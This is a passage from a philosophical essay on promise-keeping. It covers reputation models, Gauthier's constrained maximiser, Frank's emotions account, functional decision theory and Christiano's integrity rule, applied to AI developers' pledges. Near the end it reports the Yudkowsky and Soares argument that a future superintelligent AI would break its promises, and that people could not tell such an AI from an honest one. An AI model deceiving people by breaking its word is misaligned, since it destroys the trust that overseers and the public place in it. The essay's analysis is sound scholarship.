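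A broken promise does less damage to a company with a good record. Suppose an auditor gives a clean report 90 per cent of the time when the company has kept its promise and 30 per cent of the time when it has not, and that customers expect an opportunist to break its promise. If customers are 50 per cent sure that the company is honest, one bad report cuts their confidence to 12.5 per cent. If they are 99 per cent sure, one bad report cuts it only to 93 per cent, and it takes three to bring it below half. An opportunist with a long good record therefore gains by occasionally breaking a promise. Each breach barely lowers customers' confidence, but over many rounds the company gets more bad reports than an honest one would, and observers notice the difference.

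Levine and Fudenberg's bound still holds, because it concerns the company's average payoff measured from the start, with distant rounds discounted. But however patient the company is, belief in its honesty eventually falls so low that the bound no longer guarantees much. Cripps and colleagues conclude that a lasting reputation needs some source of fresh doubt about the company's type. Wolitzky reports a later model in which the company's type has a small chance of being redrawn at random in every round. This is enough to restore the guarantee at every stage, because observers never become certain that they face an opportunist, so the company always benefits from rebuilding its reputation.

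Forgetful observers can have a similar effect. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei 2023) analyses customers who know only how many times a seller cheated in its last *K* sales, much as eBay has shown totals of good and bad ratings for the past six months. The seller can secure its commitment payoff even if *K* is 1. Customers can be sure of doing well only if *K* is below some cutoff. When *K* is larger, more customers see each offence, but they have less reason to react to it. If a seller cheats once in every 36 sales, a customer who sees one offence in the last 36 puts the chance of being the next victim at about 1 in 36, and buys anyway.

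This result depends on the assumption in Pei's main model that a seller gains less from cheating when customers trust it. Wolitzky describes a model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which the seller gains more from cheating when trust is high. In that model, trust grows slowly after each offence, and the seller cheats as soon as its visible record is clean. The promise game is closer to Liu and Skrzypacz's model, since A gains more from breaking its promise when it is more confident that B will keep its own. So whether a clean recent record is reassuring depends on how much the resulting trust has added to the temptation to cheat.

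All these observers deal with the company once, or care only about the present. A government, a large investor or a rival developer also plans ahead, and the guarantee may then fail. Atakan and Ekmekci (2009), in *Reputation with Long Run Players and Imperfect Observation*, start from earlier findings that reputation results can break down between two equally patient players. Wolitzky explains one reason. A legislature that has watched a developer behave well for years may suspect that the developer will stop once the legislature drops its plans to regulate. The developer cannot disprove this while regulation is still pending.

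### Do these models take honesty for granted?

In these models, an opportunist profits from imitating honest companies only if observers think that an honest type is possible. A defender of the disposition account could object that the models therefore assume what they were meant to replace. But the assumption is weaker than the objection suggests, because observers need not think that this company is honest. In the example, they start out 99 per cent sure that it is an opportunist, and an opportunist keeps its promises only for the sake of its later payoffs.

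In the standard models, the 1 per cent belief is also the true frequency, so if observers are right, one company in a hundred is honest. If none were honest, observers who studied enough companies would gradually find this out. For any given discount factor, the guarantee disappears as their belief that a company is honest approaches zero. The account therefore works only if some parties are honest or observers keep overestimating how many are. The table of waiting times shows that very few honest parties are enough.

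Commitment types in reputation models need not be constrained maximisers. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* that any finitely repeated game with commitment types is strategically equivalent to one in which observers are only unsure about the players' payoffs. A company can therefore have a reputation for keeping promises if customers suspect that its founders, like Hume's honest man, would be so ashamed of a breach that they would rather keep their word. Gauthier makes the stronger claim that keeping an agreement can be rational even when a breach would be better for the agent, all things considered. The reputation models don't support that claim, because they stipulate what the commitment type does without arguing that it is rational.

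There is good evidence that some people care about honesty for its own sake, including several experiments cited by Fudenberg and colleagues. In *Trust among Internet Traders*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) report experiments in which sellers' own wish to be trustworthy could not sustain trade without a feedback system, but largely solved the problem when combined with a well-designed one. This suggests that both accounts are needed to explain trustworthy behaviour in markets.

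An observer can still explain why a particular company kept a particular promise without appealing to a disposition to honour agreements, so the redundancy claim holds for that question. But to explain why anyone trusted a company before it had a record, it helps to suppose that someone would have kept the promise even with no reputation at stake. In these models, being honest brings no advantage over seeming honest, because an opportunist with the same payoffs as the honest type can always copy it and so do at least as well. Gauthier's constrained maximiser gains only when others can judge its disposition from more than its conduct.

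Wolitzky adds that a company that always keeps its word does not necessarily convince observers that it is the commitment type. They can rely on its next promise, but they may have learned nothing about what it will do once keeping its word is no longer in its interest.

### Whose character?

The models treat a company as one player with one character, though the people who decide for it come and go. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, gave a reason why even self-interested decision-makers might protect its reputation. In his example, each owner buys the company's name for a price *p*, deals with one customer, and sells the name on. An owner who honours the customer's trust earns 1 and recovers *p*. An owner who abuses it earns 2 but cannot sell the name afterwards. Honouring the trust is therefore more profitable when *p* is more than 1. Shares can give a company's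 decision-makers the same incentive today, provided that they still hold them when a breach becomes known.

Kreps also had an answer to the problem that no promise can cover every situation. Itoh (2016), in *A Retrospective*, explains that Kreps understood corporate culture as a set of principles for cases that nobody foresaw. Employees need to know the principle to judge whether their superiors have applied it faithfully, and without that shared understanding a reputation for fair dealing cannot form. A published charter might do the same for a company's dealings with the public. It does not have to settle every case, but it has to be clearer than a pledge to act "responsibly", so that outsiders can agree on what would count as a breach.

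A firm's good name does not guarantee that its present managers have the character the name suggests. In Tadelis's (2001) model in *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, both good and opportunistic sellers can buy names with a track record, and there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy them. Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole, in a 1989 passage quoted by Rietz, remarked that economists had not clarified what stops individuals from milking their firm's reputation. Sometimes the firm bears the loss for one executive's decision. In the early 1990s the investment bank First Boston failed to pay the high bonuses that one of its leaders had promised. According to Fudenberg and colleagues, many key staff, including more than a dozen managing directors, then left for its rival Merrill Lynch.

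An organisation can, it seems, have a disposition to keep its promises if its rules or its people would obstruct a profitable breach. Engineers might refuse to carry out the breach, or the charter might give a veto to a body that gains nothing from it. Outsiders can inspect such arrangements more easily than a person's mind, which gives organisations an advantage on the point where Binmore thinks Gauthier's argument fails. But the arrangements must bind the people with the most to gain from a breach. If the directors can amend the charter whenever doing so is profitable, it constrains them no more than a private resolution to keep the promise would.

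A company's character can also change when a new chief executive or owner replaces the staff and rewrites the rules, which in the models amounts to drawing a new type. Suppose customers are certain that a company's present leaders are honest, but each year there is a one in ten chance that new leaders take over, and only 1 per cent of new leaders are honest. The chance that honest leaders are in charge is 90 per cent after one year, 59 per cent after five and 48 per cent after seven. A promise that falls due in seven years is therefore less likely than not to be kept, unless new leaders would have their own reasons to keep it.

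## Gauthier's argument for a disposition to keep agreements

The reputation models include a few players who always keep their word, but modellers do not have to explain why. In chapter 6 of *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier tried to show that keeping an agreement can be rational even when nobody could punish a breach.

### Two kinds of maximiser

In Gauthier's full definition, a constrained maximiser is willing to do her part in an agreement if its terms are fair and she would do at least as well if everyone followed it as if everyone pursued their own interests. She then estimates how likely the others are to do their part. Mintoff points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) that she goes ahead if she expects more from cooperating than she would get if nobody cooperated. She does not compare keeping her promise with breaking it.

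Suppose a constrained maximiser thinks there is an even chance that B will keep its promise. In the promise game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she expects 1.5 from keeping her own promise and 3 from breaking it. A straightforward maximiser, who always chooses the act with the highest expected payoff, would therefore break the promise. The constrained maximiser keeps hers because 1.5 is more than the 1 that each side gets when both break their promises. If she thought B had less than a one in three chance of keeping its promise, she would break hers, so known cheats cannot take advantage of her.

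Gauthier calls an agreement fair if it makes the largest concession as small as possible. A side's concession is the share of its maximum possible gain that it gives up. In the promise game, each side gets 1 without an agreement and could hope for at most about 4.3, by breaking its promises just often enough to leave the other with 1. If both always keep their promises, each gets 3 and concedes 40 per cent. In the repeated-game equilibrium where A breaks every third promise and B keeps all of its own, A concedes 20 per cent and B concedes 70 per cent, so a constrained maximiser in B's place would not feel bound by those terms.

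Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, sees the constrained maximiser's way of thinking as a kind of team reasoning. He imagines two footballers who must each go left or right without consulting each other. If both go left, they have a 10 per cent chance of scoring, if both go right, 11 per cent, and otherwise none. A player who asks only what he should do, given what his teammate will do, finds no decisive reason to go right, because right is better only if the teammate goes right too. He finds one when he asks what the two of them should do. A constrained maximiser likewise works out which combination of actions the parties to a promise would agree on, and does her part provided she expects the others to do theirs. Sugden also rejects Binmore's claim that the payoffs make keeping a promise in a one-shot game contradictory. He takes payoffs to record what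 a person would choose if the outcome depended on her alone, which leaves open what she should do when it also depends on someone else.

### Choosing what kind of party to be

Breaking an agreement dominates keeping it in a single meeting. Gauthier therefore compares dispositions instead of acts, because B can respond to A's disposition before A acts. In his first version, everyone can see everyone else's disposition. If A is a straightforward maximiser, others expect it to break its promises, so they break theirs and A gets 1. If A is a constrained maximiser, it gets 3 with other constrained maximisers and 1 with everyone else. When half the population is constrained, A can expect 2 from being constrained and 1 from being straightforward.

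Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier next supposes that they are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and both keep their promises. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser trusts a straightforward one, who then breaks his promise. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. In all other meetings, both sides break their promises and each get 1.

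A constrained maximiser gets 3 instead of 1 when she meets and recognises another, which has probability *rp*. She gets 0 instead of 1 when she trusts a cheat, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her expected payoff is

1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximiser gets 5 instead of 1 whenever he meets a constrained maximiser who trusts him, so his expected payoff is

1 + 4*rq*.

Her payoff is higher than his if

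*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

If half the population is constrained, *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*. In any prisoner's dilemma, *p*/*q* must exceed the sum of the same two terms, with gains and losses measured from mutual breach. The first is the gain from cheating a keeper divided by the gain from mutual keeping (here 4/2). The second is a trusting party's loss to a cheat divided by the gain from mutual keeping (here 1/2), multiplied by (1 − *r*)/*r*. Gauthier's formula matches this condition, with the payoffs scaled so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, as it does in a repeated game. If the payoff for cheating a keeper were 21 instead of 5, *p* would have to be more than 10.5 times *q*.

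In this calculation, two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both break their promises. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extended the argument to cover accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximiser mistakes another for a cheat and breaks her promise while the other keeps his. In the promise game, such accidents help constrained maximisers slightly on average, because the payoffs of 5 and 0 average 2.5, while mutual breach gives each 1.

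Stating the condition in terms of accuracy makes it easier to judge whether people could meet it. Suppose that everyone judges each partner's disposition independently and is right equally often about both kinds of partner. The last column of the table shows how often they must be right for constraint to be advantageous, allowing for accidental exploitation.

| Share of constrained maximisers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy needed |
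|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 68% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 86% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 98% |

Constrained maximisers must be clearly better at recognising one another than someone guessing, who would be right half the time. They can still make many mistakes if there are plenty of other constrained maximisers. If there are few, almost any error does too much harm, and Gauthier accepts that being one would not be in a person's interest in "a world of Fooles".

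### Can everyone choose at once?

In Gauthier's argument, a person takes other people's dispositions as fixed and looks for the best disposition to have. Franssen objects that the argument therefore works only for one rational actor joining people who simply follow rules. Mintoff finds the assumption inconsistent, since Gauthier insists that people deciding whether to keep a promise must treat others as choosers like themselves. Gauthier called the choice of a disposition a "heuristic device", a vivid way of saying that a rational disposition is one that benefits the person who has it. Mintoff thinks this does not help, because whether a disposition benefits someone still depends on which dispositions other people have.

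Suppose that everyone can choose whether to be constrained, and that people judge one another correctly 80 per cent of the time. With the payoffs of the promise game, constrained people do better than Fooles if they make up more than about 17 per cent of the population. Above that share everyone has a reason to be constrained, and below it everyone has a reason to be a Foole, so a population of either kind is stable. Gauthier therefore has a good argument that no one in a population of promise-keepers would gain by changing, but not that rational people who start as Fooles would become constrained. The folk theorem similarly shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that players will come to cooperate.

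Another difficulty is that two constrained maximisers may each be waiting for the other. If A will keep its promise only if it expects B to, and B will keep its promise only if it expects A to, their dispositions don't settle what either will do, even if each can see the other's perfectly. Two AI developers who each sincerely offer to pause if the other does could both carry on. Gauthier could define a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximisers, but Mintoff objects that this definition is circular. Richmond Campbell, another critic, suggested looking for a simpler trait, such as being ready to return a favour when the other side has already done its part. A party can have this trait without guessing what anyone else expects. A straightforward maximiser lacks it, since he would accept the favour and not return it.

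*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes another way out. Researchers at their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote programs that could inspect one another's code. One of these, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. So the two sides need not wait on each other for ever, but the proof requires each to see completely how the other decides, which no company or person offers.

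### Selective honesty

The argument compares only two dispositions, and a third might do better than both. The philosopher Peter Danielson described an agent who keeps a promise only if the other side would otherwise break its own. With a discerning partner, this agent keeps its word and gets 3, as a constrained maximiser would. With someone who keeps promises regardless, it breaks its word and gets 5, while a constrained maximiser still gets 3. It therefore does better than a constrained maximiser if some of its partners keep promises regardless. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site gives the example of a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. An AI developer with this disposition would keep its promises to customers who audit it but break those it made to members of the public who take its word.

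A defender of Gauthier could reply that discerning people will avoid anyone they see cheating the naive, but they will do so only if they find out and care, and they may reasonably expect the cheater to stay honest with them. Mintoff believed that even when people have many dispositions to choose from and recognise each other's imperfectly, some disposition other than straightforward maximising would be rational, though not constrained maximisation. Selective honesty is enough for someone relying on a promise only if they can check whether it is being kept.

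### From the disposition to the act

In his second step, Gauthier argues that if A does well to be a constrained maximiser, it is rational for A to act as one. Once B has trusted A and kept its promise, this requires A to keep its own promise and get 3, when it could get 5 by breaking it. Critics have attacked this step most.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily so irrational that threats no longer work on him, and the robber can see this. Taking the drug is rational, but that does not make what he does under its influence rational. Parfit could similarly say that A may have been wise to become a promise-keeper and still be making a mistake each time it keeps a promise at a loss.

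In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier narrowed his claim, holding that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent can still expect to do better by completing it than if she had never adopted it. A promise passes this test when the other side keeps its own, because A gets 3 and would have got 1 with no agreement. A failed threat does not pass, because someone who threatens to burn down a shared house unless the others move out, and is ignored, would do worse by setting fire to it than if he had said nothing. The narrower claim removes some of the strangest results of the original, but it does not fully answer Parfit, since the drugged man's ravings leave him better off than if he had never taken the drug.

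A better reply is that the drugged man has lost control of what he does. MacIntosh notes that Gauthier wanted to justify *voluntary* compliance. If A's disposition held it to its promise as the ropes held Odysseus to the mast, A would have no decision to justify. A would also not be in a prisoner's dilemma, since, as Mintoff points out, neither side in a prisoner's dilemma can bind itself. But if A is free to break its promise, the Foole can still ask why A should take 3 when it could get 5.

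Gauthier's answer depends on what rationality is for. Someone who judges each act separately gets 1 in dealings where someone who judges ways of deciding gets 3, and 3 is better even by the first person's standards. Sugden compares this with Thomas Schelling's defence of using any obvious clue to coordinate, as when two friends who have not agreed where to meet both go to the busier of two stations. Schelling held that a theory of rational choice must produce results at least as good as people can get without it. This is a strong argument for becoming a promise-keeper before anyone decides whether to trust you. It is weaker once B has performed, because A can then have both B's trust and the 5. The dispute is over whether to assess A's act or A's way of deciding. Comparing payoffs will not resolve it, because A gets more by breaking this agreement but also gets more by being in the habit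 of keeping agreements.

The philosopher Edward McClennen took a different approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He contrasted two ways of handling a plan that one will later be tempted to abandon. A sophisticated chooser foresees the temptation and rejects any plan she would not carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because she adopted it, unless something happens that the plan did not allow for. Suppose that B moves first. A sophisticated A knows that it would break its promise, and B knows this too, so both get 1. A resolute A plans to keep its promise if B does, and gets 3 if B can tell that it is resolute. Parfit's hitchhiker is in A's position, since a driver will rescue him from the desert only if the driver expects payment later.

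The sophisticated chooser could instead pay for an outside commitment, such as a bond that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. If the bond cost 0.5, the sophisticated chooser would end up with 2.5, still less than the resolute chooser's 3. McClennen thinks this saving shows that resolute choice is rational. His argument requires rejecting separability, the principle that a person must choose at each point as if the problem had only just begun. Someone who accepts separability will say that B's help is now in the past and that A should break its promise. McClennen's version explains A's reasoning for keeping its word more clearly than Gauthier's does, but B still needs to be able to recognise a resolute chooser.

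### Agreements that nobody made

Gauthier expects a constrained maximiser to keep more than actual promises. When people have had no chance to negotiate, he expects it to follow the terms they would have agreed on. Critics object that a hypothetical agreement gives no one a reason to act. Suppose a bank would have lent a firm money on very good terms last year if the firm had promised to close on Fridays, and the firm would have accepted. The bank never offered the loan, so the firm has no reason to close on Fridays now. A theory that relies on hypothetical agreements must therefore explain which ones count and why.

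In 2013 Gauthier replied that since people cannot hold the negotiation, following the terms they would have reached brings their society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This will appeal to people who already value such a society, but the Foole may not care about it. The objection does not affect promises that a party actually made and got something for. For example, an AI developer that recruited staff by promising them resources for safety research has received their work. But the objection does apply to the claim that a developer is bound by a safety standard it never accepted, on the grounds that any rational developer would have accepted it.

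### Feelings that other people can read

Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, observed that readers had been most sceptical of Gauthier's idea that people could choose a disposition that would constrain their later choices. Like Chiotis after him, he found no account of how they could do it. The economist Robert Frank had proposed a mechanism in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that does not require people to choose the disposition, because feelings such as guilt make cheating unpleasant straight away. Frank imagines a talented cook and a good manager opening a restaurant together. The cook can take kickbacks from suppliers, the manager can steal from the till, and neither can catch the other. Two people who only calculate their interests cannot run this business, but two who would feel terrible about cheating can, if each can tell that the other is like that.

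Frank thinks people can often tell who is honest, because some signs of emotion, such as a blush or a change in the voice, are hard to fake or hide. He expects honest people and cheats to coexist. If nearly everybody were honest, few people would bother to look for the signs, and cheats would do well. As cheats became more common, it would be worth looking again, and honest people would do better by finding one another.

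With Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan, Frank tested whether strangers could tell who would cooperate. Small groups talked for half an hour, then each person privately played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the others and predicted what they would do. About a quarter of the choices were to defect, but partners whom subjects expected to defect did so about 60 per cent of the time. This is much better than chance and counts against Binmore's dismissal of the idea that people can see one another's dispositions. It does not establish that honesty was advantageous, because Gauthier's condition depends on how often cheats are mistaken for honest people. Subjects who rarely predicted defection could be right in most of those predictions and still miss many cheats.

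Frank's honest person also differs slightly from Gauthier's. Like Hume's honest man, the cook keeps his promise because his guilt about cheating would outweigh the money, and a straightforward maximiser with the same feelings would do the same. This lets Frank avoid the disputed step from the disposition to the act. But he gives a person who feels no guilt no reason to keep the promise, even though his account implies that the person would have been better off born or brought up to feel it.

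Frank's account is harder to apply to a company, because outsiders seldom spend half an hour with the people who will decide whether it keeps a promise. The board can also have someone sincere announce a promise that the board does not intend to keep, and that person will not blush or show other signs of deceit. Staff, regulators and investors who meet the leaders in person can judge them better, but they can still be wrong.

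### Does it matter where honour came from?

Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site gives a simpler explanation of why people are honest even when cheating would go undetected. The benefits of a good reputation come much later, so natural selection could more easily produce genes for a general dislike of lying and cheating than genes for keeping promises only when reputation was at stake. On this account, honour is a shortcut that evolved through repeated dealings, and it sometimes leads people to keep promises against their own interest. In Frank's account, honour benefits people even in a one-shot dealing, because partners can see it and choose honest people. Both explanations may be partly true.

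The site supports the shortcut with examples of the limits of honour. Not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers or foreigners. Europeans broke treaties with Native American peoples who could no longer resist, and many rulers have betrayed the backers who brought them to power. These examples are consistent with honour being a feeling that evolved among people who needed each other. They are weaker evidence against Frank, because he also expects honour to be imperfect and the site does not compare how often people kept such promises with how often they broke them.

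If this account is right, repeated dealings explain why people have a sense of honour, but the sense of honour is still needed to explain what they do now. Someone who repays a secret debt to a dying friend gains nothing from later dealings. To predict the repayment, an observer needs to know that the person has a settled dislike of cheating, however it arose. Binmore's evidence that people stop cooperating as they gain experience of games with strangers suggests that this dislike can fade, but a person who faces a situation only once has little time to unlearn it.

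The origin of honour does not settle whether there is a reason to act on it. Parents who learn that love for children evolved because it helped genes to spread do not gain a reason to stop loving theirs. But the shortcut account does weaken one kind of support for Gauthier. If people keep promises at a loss because selection could not produce anything more precise, the fact that they do so is no evidence that it is rational.

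The site uses the account to argue that people should not rely on promises from a future superintelligent AI, because training would probably not produce the same shortcut as human evolution and people could not tell an AI that would keep its word from one that would break it. The second point is Gauthier's condition with a high *q*, and it applies to any promiser whose intentions outsiders cannot judge. The first point does not apply directly to AI developers, since people run them. But guilt is probably strongest about one's own promises to people one knows. A chief executive who inherits a predecessor's pledge to the general public may feel much less guilt about breaking it than the predecessor would.

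## Functional decision theory and choosing by policy

Critics of Gauthier's argument objected that a person can have good reason to become a promise-keeper without having good reason to keep a promise at a loss. Functional decision theory (FDT) is an attempt to close this gap. Its proponents hold that a person's decision whether to keep a promise also determines how others will have predicted she would act, so the other side's trust may depend on her decision.

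### The hitchhiker's sums

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses Parfit's hitchhiker to show how the theory works. A man is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She can't make him pay once there, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Being left to die would be equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

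Under causal decision theory, a person should choose the act with the best effects. Once the hitchhiker is in the city, paying does nothing for him, so he would keep the money. If he foresees this in the desert, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him there.

An FDT agent reasons differently about what would happen if he did not pay. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the driver and the hitchhiker to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. If both work, both show 7,336, and it makes no sense to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stays the same. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, meaning that two systems depend on the same function because both compute it. The driver works out in the desert what the hitchhiker will work out in the city. So when he imagines refusing to pay, he should also imagine that she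 foresaw it and drove off. He thinks he is settling the answer to a question she has already tried to answer, not sending a signal back in time.

Correlation alone does not make one thing depend on another. If two calculators both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other. Similarly, if a driver picked up only hitchhikers in good shoes, and people in good shoes usually paid, her choice would not depend on what any particular hitchhiker was going to decide.

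Suppose that the driver predicts correctly with probability *a*, and count being left in the desert as 0. A man whose policy is to pay gets a ride with probability *a* and ends up with 999,000, so he can expect 999,000*a*. A man whose policy is not to pay gets a ride only when the driver is wrong, so he can expect 1,000,000(1 − *a*). Paying is the better policy when

*a* > 1,000,000/1,999,000,

or about 0.5003. With the driver's 99 per cent accuracy, the payer can expect 989,010 and the non-payer 10,000. A driver who did only slightly better than tossing a coin would be enough, because the ride is worth a thousand times the fare.

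Most promises have less lopsided payoffs. Suppose that in the promise game B moves first and keeps its promise only if it predicts that A will keep its own. A policy of keeping gives A an expected 1 + 2*a*, and a policy of breaking gives it 5 − 4*a*, so keeping is better only if *a* is more than two thirds. This means the odds of a correct prediction must be better than two to one. Gauthier's condition requires the same odds when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser. The table shows how this threshold changes as the payoff for a breach grows, beside the discount factor at which grim trigger would be sufficient to sustain promise-keeping in an endlessly repeated game.

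| A's payoff for breaking | Discount factor needed in a repeated game | Accuracy of prediction needed under FDT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 91% |
| 101 | 0.98 | 98% |

FDT therefore does not ensure that a developer keeps its promise when the gain from breaking it is very large. A gain large enough to outweigh the value of long future cooperation is also large enough to outweigh the risk that a fairly accurate predictor foresees the breach.

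B's accuracy matters here only because it makes B's trust depend on what A will do. If nine partners in ten keep their word, B can be right nine times in ten just by trusting everyone. A therefore has to compare how likely B was to trust it as a keeper with how likely B was to trust it as a breaker. With a payoff of 5 for breaking, A should keep its promise only if the first probability is more than twice the second. If B trusts everyone, A's policy doesn't affect B's trust, and an FDT agent with no later dealings to consider has no reason to keep its word. An FDT agent can therefore behave much like Danielson's selectively honest agent, which keeps its word to people who can tell keepers from breakers and cheats people who trust everyone.

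Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone in the desert would gladly bind himself to pay if he could, and that if binding oneself is rational, so is predictably acting as if one had. Like McClennen, they add that this saves the resources an outside commitment would take. But they put most weight on the fact that people who choose this way get out of the desert.

A causal decision theorist can accept some of this. If he expects someone to predict him tomorrow, causal decision theory recommends changing how he decides today, because the change will have good effects. But he would not apply the new way of deciding to predictions people made before he changed. So the two theories disagree less about which policy to adopt in advance than about whether to honour trust that others have already given.

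### When FDT adds a reason

Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so an FDT agent still takes into account the lost customers and angry partners that would result from breaking a promise. FDT adds a reason for keeping a promise without removing any. In the table, "causal reasoner" means a self-interested party who keeps promises only because of the consequences that will follow.

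| | Later dealings are worth more than the breach | Nothing later depends on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| **B's trust depended closely on what A would do** | Both keep | Causal reasoner breaks, FDT agent keeps |
| **B's trust did not depend on it** | Both keep | Both break |

The accounts differ in only one of the four cases, and that case is narrower than it looks because most trust rests on a track record. A company's record shows only what it does while it has customers to lose. If a customer relies on the record alone, their prediction does not depend on how the company decides once it has nothing left to lose, so an FDT agent in charge of the company would break the promise too. FDT makes a difference only if someone had some insight into what the company would do in that situation.

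### Trust already given

Critch, in *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, thinks that such cases are common. He starts from a puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares show to be equivalent to the hitchhiker's. A person faces two glass boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected her to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. She sees the million, so taking both boxes would get her an extra $1,000, but people who would take both seldom see the million.

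Paying can still be the better policy when the predictor is fallible, though many people think otherwise. Critch replies to them with the example of a predictor who has perfect insight only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses at random. If the driver in the desert were like this, and her guesses were equally likely to go either way, she would rescue 55 per cent of payers and 45 per cent of non-payers. Payers could expect 549,450 and non-payers 450,000.

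Critch argues that you are in a situation of this kind whenever someone considers what you are like and then gives you an opportunity, hoping you won't exploit it. He says you should be loyal even if you no longer like the person and nobody would find out. The reason is stronger the more valuable the opportunity was and the better the person understood you. He thinks it is a mistake to treat such loyalty as a sunk cost, because the part of you that is deciding can't be sure it isn't running in the imagination of the person who is still working out whether to trust you.

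The argument about imagination is the weaker part. A driver who judges a man's honesty from his face is not reproducing the man's reasoning, so the man has little reason to wonder whether he exists only in the driver's imagination. The case for a policy of loyalty doesn't need this idea. It requires that the driver's decision depended on the man's, that the opportunity is valuable and that the temptation is comparatively small. In the promise game, a partner with Critch's 10 per cent insight would trust keepers 55 per cent of the time and breakers 45 per cent of the time, so a policy of keeping would give A 2.1 and a policy of breaking 2.8.

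### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a rule that gives similar advice without requiring anyone to estimate how well others predicted them. Hoffman's *Taking integrity literally* quotes it in full. Christiano weighs the consequences of each act as usual, but pretends that choosing an act causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he includes the harm from the other person having known that he would.

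In the promise game, the rule makes a breach count as 1 instead of 5, because B would not have trusted a party it knew to be a promise-breaker. Keeping the promise counts as 3. The rule has the same effect as FDT with a perfect predictor. It also applies beyond promises, so someone thinking of passing on a secret has to count the loss of never having been told it. The rule does not make promises absolute, because something more important can outweigh the disadvantage of having been known as a promise-breaker.

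Other people do not really know in advance what Christiano will do. He replies that their expectations must come from somewhere, and that almost every source gives him some reason to act with integrity. The table sorts his reasons by whether they work through reputation.

| Reason for integrity | Does it work through reputation? |
|---|---|
| The other person may find out and expect the same next time | Yes |
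| Others may hear about it | Yes |
| People may think worse of others who resemble him, and he cares about them | Yes, but the cost falls on others |
| People who resemble him tend to decide as he does, and he wants them to treat him well | No, this needs FDT or a similar theory |
| The other person partly worked out how he would decide | No, this needs FDT or a similar theory |
| People can partly read character, so being trustworthy leads them to trust him | No, this is Gauthier's and Frank's reason |

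He concludes that adding up these reasons gives about the same result as pretending that everyone knew. This is plausible for someone who has many dealings with people who know him. It is less plausible for his last dealing, because the reasons that depend on reputation disappear and the others have to be enough on their own.

Christiano thinks that such extreme cases are very rare, and that people overestimate how much a low chance of being caught should change their behaviour. Suppose Alice has either a 50 per cent or a 5 per cent chance of noticing that Bob has cheated her. If she catches him when the chance was only 5 per cent, she should react about ten times as strongly, partly because cheating that she rarely notices takes a heavier penalty to deter. Bob would then lose the same amount on average in either case.

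This works only while Alice has a heavier penalty to impose. With the discount factor of 0.72 used earlier, B's heaviest penalty in the promise game is to break every promise from the next round on, which reduces A's payoff by about 5.1. If B has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the breach, A's expected loss is 2.6, more than the 2 it gains. If B has a 5 per cent chance, the loss would have to be 40 to deter A, far more than B can impose. Other people could add to the penalty by shunning A, but only if they believed B.

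A simpler argument for the rule is that a person may prefer always to act with integrity if he would lose only a little by it, because working out the exceptions takes effort and makes him less useful as an ally. This seems right for most people in ordinary life, but it gives much less guidance to someone who could gain a fortune from a breach.

### What if the people who know are hostile?

Hoffman endorses something like the rule but thinks it explains only one part of integrity, keeping one's word to other people. In his view it does not explain integrity of character, because it makes a person's conduct depend on what others would think. He asks Christiano about someone hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. If everyone has to know what kind of person she is, her neighbours will know that she defies the regime, which is a large disadvantage.

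Christiano answers that she need only imagine the neighbours knowing that *if* she were a dissident, she would act subversively, and need not imagine telling them that she is one. Hoffman replies that revealing even this would be unsafe under the Nazis, since conformist groups punish people who have principles of their own, including those who happen to agree with them. In his view, the rule fails as soon as a sufficiently violent gang demands that a person surrender her principles. He suspects the answer lies in separating the cooperative parts of a relationship, in which people try to inform each other, from the adversarial parts, in which they try to conceal things.

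The same difficulty can arise for a company. Suppose an AI developer has promised the public not to sell its models for some purpose, and a powerful government wants to buy them for that purpose. If the developer considers the effects of everyone knowing that it would refuse, it must weigh the government's anger as well as the public's trust, and following the rule might mean breaking its promise. It could instead count only the expectations of the people it made the promise to. That would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by keeping one's word, but the developer would need a reason other than the rule itself for doing so.

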